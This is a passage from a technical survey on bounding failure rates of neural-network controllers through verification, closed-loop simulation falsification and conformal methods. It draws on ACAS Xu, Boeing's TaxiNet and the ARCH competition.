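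Li and colleagues reduce the undecided mass by placing the splits better. They sample a region, keep mainly the inputs whose outputs are close to violating the property, and fit a decision tree that cuts the region along the apparent boundary. A verifier then checks each piece. On nine ACAS Xu networks with normally distributed inputs, this left 1.5% to 7.6% of the mass undecided after 47 seconds to six and a half minutes. An earlier method, ProbStar, left 4.6% to 12.0% and usually took longer. The comparison lists the method of Boetius and colleagues only as timing out after two hours, which is a little unfair because it would have had valid limits by then. On a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, Li and colleagues left 8% to 65% undecided, so the bound w alone is not very informative there.

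For networks with many inputs, splitting on neurons works better than splitting the input box. In *BaB-prob*, Wang and Tsiotras (2025) tested whether a property holds with a probability of at least 95%, with two minutes per problem. Their neuron-splitting method answered over 99% of the problems on sentence classifiers with 30 inputs and 57% on CIFAR-100 images, while the box-splitting method of Boetius and colleagues answered 42% and 7%. On ACAS Xu, box splitting did better, answering 92% of the problems against 48%. Wang and Tsiotras estimate the probability masses by sampling, so their answers are not guaranteed, although their confidence was above 99.99% on nearly all problems. A 95% threshold also allows a failure probability of up to 5%, far above one in a billion.

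| Method | Inputs in the tests | Result | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProVe | uniform | overestimate of the violation rate | certain |
| Exact counting | uniform | violation rate | certain |
| CountingProVe | uniform | lower bound | statistical |
| ε-ProVe | uniform | upper bound and a set of regions | statistical |
| Boetius and colleagues | uniform or discrete | lower and upper limits | certain |
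| Li and colleagues | normal | lower and upper limits | certain |
| Wang and Tsiotras | normal | whether a rate meets a threshold | statistical in practice |

### What a falsification search adds

A counterexample in the undecided part proves that the property is false, but the failure rate can still be zero. With continuous inputs, a single point has probability zero, and the inputs that violate the property may all be isolated points, as in the competition's 3-SAT networks.

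If the margin is clearly negative and the network's output changes continuously, inputs close to the counterexample violate the property too. The failure rate is then above zero, as long as the input distribution gives that neighbourhood some probability. A limit on how fast the output can change gives a lower bound on the failure rate. The spike network g reaches 1 at x = 0.501, half a unit above the permitted 0.5, and its output changes by at most 1,000 per unit of input, so every input within 0.0005 of 0.501 violates the property. Under uniform inputs this interval has a mass of 0.001, which in this example is the whole failure rate. Without such a limit, the team can use the verifier to prove that a small box around the counterexample violates the property throughout, and add the mass of that box to v.

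Until someone does this, we can learn very little about the failure rate from a counterexample. FFN's counterexamples show that ACAS Xu network 1_6 violates property 2, but the bounds Li and colleagues computed under normally distributed inputs only put its failure rate between zero and 1.5%.

A search that finds no violation does not lower the bound on the failure rate. If the undecided part of the input space has probability 0.02, the bound is still 0.02 after a million steps of gradient descent without a violation. Only random draws lower it, including any random starting points of the search. If 128 random draws from the undecided part produced no violation, the bound would fall to 0.00046.

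### Several undecided properties

A project usually has more than one undecided property. If it computes a separate 95% bound for each of 50 properties, it should expect up to two or three of the bounds to be wrong. The remedy is the same as for testing several versions of a network: divide the permitted 5% by the number of properties, m. The 3 in 3w/n then becomes ln(m/0.05):

| Properties | Bound on each failure rate |
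|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0w/n |
| 10 | 5.3w/n |
| 100 | 7.6w/n |
| 1,000 | 9.9w/n |

With this correction, testing a thousand properties takes only 3.3 times as many draws per property as testing one. The correction is valid even if the properties fail together or the team tests them on the same inputs. But m has to include every property the team tested, not just those whose results it chose to report.

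If the team wants to know how frequently the system violates at least one of its properties, as is often the case, it can combine them into one property that holds when all of them hold. The undecided mass is then the probability that an input falls in an undecided region of at least one property, and no correction is necessary.

Suppose 100 properties each have an undecided mass of 0.0002, in regions that do not overlap, so the combined mass is 0.02. If 3,000 draws from the combined regions find no violations, the upper bound on the rate of any violation is 0.00002. If the same 3,000 draws are split into 30 per property, the corrected bounds add up to 0.0045, which is over 200 times as large.

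### When the input distribution is wrong

A proof holds for every input in a region, no matter how often inputs fall there, but w and the sample both depend on the input distribution. If the verifier leaves only the interval from 0.5 to 0.502 undecided for the spike network, w is 0.002 under uniform inputs but 1 if every input in use falls in that interval.

A small error in the assumed distribution can greatly increase a strict bound. Suppose the assumed distribution gives every set of inputs a probability within 0.01 of the true one. The bound of 0.00002 then becomes 0.01002, because the extra 0.01 might fall entirely on violations. A more specific assumption about the error can raise the bound less. If no input in the undecided part is more than ten times as likely as the team assumed, the bound rises tenfold, to 0.0002.

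Ray and Thakkar assume the input distribution is known exactly and leave estimated distributions to future work. *Propagation of Interval Belief Structures and Imprecise Copulas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes how to compute sound bounds on the probability when the input distribution and the dependence between inputs are known only imprecisely. Its developers have not yet implemented the method.

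The failure rate is meaningless when someone chooses inputs to cause a failure. If even one counterexample exists and an adversary can find it, the network fails every time they submit it, however small w is.

An adversary who can only slightly alter random inputs is easier to limit. The relevant mass is the probability that a random input lies within reach of the undecided part. If that part is a five-dimensional box with sides of 0.1, and the adversary can change each coordinate by up to 0.01, the sides grow to 0.12 and the mass under uniform inputs grows about 2.5 times. The factor 3/n no longer applies, because an input that passes may have a neighbour that fails.

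If the undecided regions are boxes, the system can check during operation whether each input falls inside one and, if so, pass it to a simpler backup controller. Marzari and colleagues suggest a similar safeguard, which uses the list of violating inputs to block unsafe actions. The network then never acts on an undecided input, and w becomes the share of inputs that the backup must handle. An adversary can still push that share to 100%, so the backup must be safe even if it runs all the time.

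## What changes when the whole system is simulated

Closed-loop simulation tests requirements on the whole system, for example that an aircraft must stay near the runway centreline. The ACAS Xu cases in the first section showed that a system can meet such a requirement even when its network violates a property specified for the network, and can also fail the requirement when the network satisfies that property.

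### When a property and a requirement disagree

In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) study an emergency braking system whose network detects obstacles in camera images. The car must stay more than 5 metres from any obstacle. They simulate the car with a classifier that is always right, then with one that is always wrong. A network error can matter only in situations where the car is safe with the first classifier and unsafe with the second.

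Suppose a car approaches a parked vehicle at 20 metres per second, can brake at 8 metres per second squared, and must stay more than 5 metres from the vehicle throughout a 5-second simulation. Stopping takes 25 metres, so a perfect classifier keeps the car safe if the vehicle is more than 30 metres away at the start. If the classifier never detects the vehicle, the car travels 100 metres, which is safe only if the vehicle starts more than 105 metres away. A classifier error can therefore cause a violation only when the starting distance is between 30 and 105 metres. *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* (2018) reports that this approach found some misclassifications that led to system failures and others that did not.

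The method treats the always-wrong classifier as the worst case. That is plausible for brakes, but in a steering system intermittent errors might be worse than constant ones. Dreossi and colleagues also describe a version that skips the always-wrong run and searches everywhere the system would be safe with a perfect classifier.

Conversely, a network can meet its property inside a system that fails. This is a concern for ACAS Xu, which switches between 45 networks as an encounter develops. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from near-collisions to find encounters that lead to them. They assumed that sensors are perfect, the aircraft obeys every advisory instantly and the intruder flies straight. Even so, the search usually found a near-collision in under a minute. In one encounter, the aircraft was already moving out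 of the intruder's path when the system turned it back.

A proof about the network can also prove the whole system safe if the property is chosen for that purpose. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer start from a control envelope, a set of permitted actions for each state that has already been proved safe for unlimited time. For cruise control, it gives the accelerations that are safe at each distance and relative speed. The property to prove is that the network always chooses a permitted action. If it holds, the system is safe, provided the equations of motion are right. A violation does not prove the system unsafe, because the envelope may be stricter than necessary.

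A pass in closed-loop simulation leaves the network property undecided. A team can record the network's inputs during simulation to check whether the vehicle ever reached the undecided region. Suppose 1,000 independent runs, each with 300 network decisions, produce no input in that region. The 300,000 recorded inputs give no information about the network's outputs there, but the zero-failure bound for 1,000 runs shows with 95% confidence that at most 0.3% of runs enter the region, if real traffic resembles the simulated traffic.

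### How closed-loop falsification works

A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels has 1.8 million values, but the scene behind it may need only a few. Closed-loop falsification searches the scene:

1. Describe the scene with a few parameters, such as the time of day and the starting position, and give each a range.
2. Let an optimiser or a random sampler choose a value for each parameter.
3. Run the simulator with the network in the loop.
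4. Compute the margin of the requirement over the whole run.
5. Stop if the margin is zero or below. Otherwise pass it to the optimiser and return to step 2.

*Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson, 2026) sets out two more rules for the margin, which are needed when a requirement extends over time. The margin is the lowest value during the run if the condition must hold at every moment, and the highest value if it must hold at least once.

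Suppose an aircraft must come within 1.5 metres of the centreline in the first 10 seconds and stay there. Combining the two rules gives a margin of 1.5 minus the greatest distance from the centreline after the 10-second mark. An aircraft that is 1.2 metres off at 10 seconds and later drifts as far as 2.0 metres has a margin of −0.5.

### The Boeing taxiing study of 2020

This was the requirement for TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system. Its network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's position and heading relative to the centreline, and a conventional controller steers the aircraft. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested it with the falsification toolkit VerifAI and the flight simulator X-Plane.

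The researchers varied six parameters: two for the starting position and one each for the heading, clouds, rain and time of day. The aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centreline, and each run lasted 30 seconds. Random sampling was enough to find failures. The aircraft met the requirement in 55% of more than 4,000 runs and left the runway in 9.1%.

Fremont and colleagues plotted the margin against each parameter and found that TaxiNet did badly in the early morning, on clear afternoons, and at an intersection that hides the runway markings. In the afternoon, the aircraft's own shadow crosses the image. When they switched off shadows in X-Plane, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. They also reran the failures with the true position in place of the network's estimate. Every run met the requirement, so the failures came from the network, not the controller.

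They then retrained the network on new simulated images, without enlarging the training set:

| Version | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on random scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread scenes | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with extra scenes near the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

The last two versions differ by about four runway departures in 4,000 runs, which could easily be chance. The extra scenes improved performance at the intersection but worsened it along the rest of the runway. Even with the improvement, the aircraft typically strayed several metres at the intersection. Fremont and colleagues call a 14% failure rate clearly too high for a safety-critical system, and note that TaxiNet was a prototype that nobody meant to deploy.

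All these percentages are failure rates for one chosen mix of scenes, in which a third of the runs had rain. They would have been meaningless if an optimiser had chosen the runs, because it would have concentrated them where it found failures. When the team let an optimiser adapt to the failures of a retrained version, after about 1,200 runs it was placing 79% of its starts between 1,400 and 1,600 metres along the runway, around the intersection.

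### How often current tools miss a violation

The yearly ARCH competition compares falsification tools on simulated cars, aircraft, medical devices and other systems. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest edition, in which eight tools took part. The rules called for ten trials per requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per trial. Many violations were easy to find. For example, random sampling found a violation of an engine speed limit in all ten trials, after eight simulations on average.

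Other violations were much harder. The table gives the number of trials, out of ten, that found one when the tools were free to choose the shape of the input signals:

| Requirement | Random | ARIsTEO | ATheNA | CRLFal | ForeSee | Ψ-TaLiRo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car's speed stays below 120 for 20 seconds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| The gap between two cars keeps returning to at least 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
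| A network-controlled magnet settles near its target | 0 | 0 | – | – | 9 | 0 |

All three requirements are false, since the organisers' validation confirmed violations of each. Ψ-TaLiRo's results date from 2025, and its optimiser shared one budget of 1,500 simulations among all the requirements on a system. On the second requirement, the ten random searches made 15,000 runs in total, and all of them passed. By the zero-failure bound, at most 0.0002 of inputs violate the requirement, which is compatible with the violations other tools found.

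No tool was best on every requirement. ForeSee did well on the hard ones but missed the easy engine-speed violation in three of ten trials. GLLMPro, which asks a language model to propose inputs, competed only on a restricted set of signals. On those, its first simulation exceeded the car's speed limit in all ten trials, presumably by holding the throttle open. The benchmark is public, so it may have been in the model's training data. No tool found a violation of the requirement for a steam condenser controlled by a neural network, and that requirement remains undecided.

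Part-X, a second optimiser in Ψ-TaLiRo, also reports a 95% upper bound on the share of inputs that violate a requirement. For the requirement on the gap between the cars, the bound is zero, which is wrong if the violations found by other tools occupy any volume. On restricted signals, the bound is also zero for a gear-change requirement, but random sampling found a violation after 74 simulations on average, so the true share is roughly 1%. Unlike the zero-failure bound, Part-X's bound depends on statistical models fitted to the margins, so a poor fit makes it wrong.

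Bak and Tran measured how well random simulation finds the ACAS Xu near-collisions. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters each. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 near-collisions on average. When the altitude difference was changing, the average was 0.07, so at least 93% of batches contained none. In the near-collisions in this second case, the own aircraft flew at no more than 343 feet per second, while the backward search found one in which it flew at 964.

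### Errors that the simulator adds

An inaccurate simulator can produce a violation that would not happen in reality, or miss one that would. Rerunning the scenario on the real system exposes the first kind of error but not the second, because the simulation flags no scenario to rerun.

A simulator can hide a failure by omitting the conditions that cause it. If X-Plane did not draw shadows, TaxiNet's afternoon failures would not have appeared, and the results would have contained no sign of them. Simplified dynamics can also hide failures. Bak and Tran's assumptions about pilots and sensors favor the system, which makes their counterexamples more convincing but would make a pass weaker evidence of safety. They proved that a version of the system that rounds its inputs to a grid is safe for own speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, but the proof does not cover slow pilots or a turning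 intruder.

The choice of time step also affects which violations a simulation finds. Bak and Tran check for a near-collision once per second. If two aircraft fly head-on at 1,200 feet per second each, they close at 2,400 feet per second and cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in 0.42 seconds, so a check once per second would miss most such passes. In the ARCH competition, the tool FalCAuN checks signals only at separate points in time, and the validation did not confirm some of the violations it reported. The validator also rejected some throttle inputs that were just under a limit of 61.2 degrees but became exactly 61.2 in the files two tools exported.

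Replacing the physics with a learned model reduces the number of simulator runs but introduces the model's errors. Kötz and colleagues fit a model to a few runs, compute the input that it predicts will violate the requirement most, and try that input on the original system. If the violation does not occur there, they add the new run to the data and refit. This removes false violations, but the search can still miss a real one that the fitted model does not predict. ARIsTEO, which also searches a fitted model, found no violation of two of the car requirements in any of ten trials, although random sampling found violations of both every time. The results do not establish that the fitted model was the cause.

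### A learned model that leaves out a wall

*An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studies world models, programs that predict how a system will respond to each action. A language model writes the program from sampled runs, and a planner uses it to choose actions. The usual acceptance test checks that the program reproduces those runs.

In one experiment, a cart can collect a small reward on the left or a large one far to the right, behind a wall. A program without the wall is exact everywhere else, so it passes the test unless a sampled run touches the wall. Random runs often miss it, but the planner drove into the wall in all 20 episodes at every wall position:

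| Wall position | Random runs that touch the wall | Chance that 40 runs all miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31.7% | 0.00002% |
| 6 | 4.4% | 17% |
| 8 | 1.1% | 63% |
| 10 | 0.24% | 91% |

With the wall at 8, the planner earned a return of 0.02, compared with 17.77 for the same planner with a correct model. The sampled runs contained few collisions because they were random. The planner, however, maximises predicted reward, and because the wall was missing from the model, the right-hand side had the highest predicted reward. A low error rate on random runs therefore does not imply a low error rate when a planner uses the model or an optimiser searches it for failures.

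Drawing a fresh sample for the acceptance test helps only because it adds runs. With 40 runs for writing the program and 40 for checking it, the chance that all 80 miss the wall at 8 is still 40%. Even a sample that includes the missing behaviour does not guarantee a repair. GPT-5 models wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts when the sample included a contact with a simple wall or stop, but no program recovered the rule in 156 attempts when the obstacle was a two-dimensional region.

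### What comparison with real data can bound

A team can run the same scenario in the simulator and in reality, measure the difference in position, speed or any other recorded quantity, and then require a larger margin in simulation to allow for that difference. For example, if the two positions never differ by more than 0.4 metres, an aircraft that stays within 1.1 metres of the centreline in simulation stays within 1.5 metres in reality.

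A bound on the error of a single time step is often easier to get. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) uses samples to bound the gap between a model's predicted next state and the average next state of a noisy system. The bound holds over the whole state space with a stated confidence, but it depends on a limit on how quickly values can change between sampled states. No such limit holds at a hard wall, because the cart's speed drops to zero instantly when it hits.

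Errors in single steps also add up. If each step adds at most 1 centimetre and later steps do not increase the existing error, 300 steps can add 3 metres, twice what the taxiing requirement allows. If each step also increases the existing error by 1%, the total can reach almost 19 metres.

Comparing simulated runs with real ones cannot bound the effect of a condition that never occurs in the real data. If 1,000 independent real runs contain no such condition, the zero-failure bound limits its frequency to about 0.3% of similar runs, but does not limit how badly the system would behave in those runs.

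### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal prediction bounds the error of a whole run without a model of how the error arises. Suppose a team has 99 pairs of real and simulated taxi runs. It scores each pair by the largest difference between the two runs' distances from the centreline, sorts the scores and takes the 95th smallest, say 0.4 metres. If the next pair comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks, so there is at least a 95% chance that it is at most 0.4 metres.

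*Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) uses such a threshold to tighten the limits on a planned path. In the taxiing example, there is at most a 5% probability that a new run stays within 1.1 metres in simulation but exceeds the 1.5-metre limit in reality.

The guarantee assumes that the old and new runs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) sets out this condition. The guarantee therefore does not extend to rain if the comparison runs come from dry days, or to scenarios that an optimiser picks if the comparison runs were chosen at random. The paper also notes that the guarantee holds only on average. If a tenth of all runs pass the intersection, 95% coverage overall would allow the error to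 exceed the threshold in half of those runs.

The coverage is also averaged over possible sets of comparison runs, so with 99 runs in each set, about one team in 20 would get a nominal 95% threshold that covers less than 91% of future runs. Very small failure probabilities still require many comparison runs, with the minimum rising from 19 for a 95% threshold to about a billion for one that fails only once in a billion runs.

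In *Statistical Verification using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (2024), Qin, Xia and colleagues apply the idea to regions of the simulator's parameters. They fit a quick model that predicts the margin and use conformal inference to bound the model's error. If the predicted margins in a region run from 0.8 to 2.0 and the error bound is 0.5, the interval is 0.3 to 2.5, and they label the region safe because the whole interval is above zero. With an error bound of 1.0, the interval would include zero, so they would label the region unknown, split it and try again, much as a verifier does in branch and bound.

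"Safe" here means that a scenario drawn at random from an assumed distribution meets the requirement with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. This is weaker than a verifier's proof, because a safe region can contain counterexamples. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) makes the same point about sets of reachable states: a conformal set contains a future run with the stated probability, but may be far from including every state the system can reach. If the runs all come from the simulator, the guarantee of Qin and colleagues applies only to the system as simulated, without anything the simulator leaves out.
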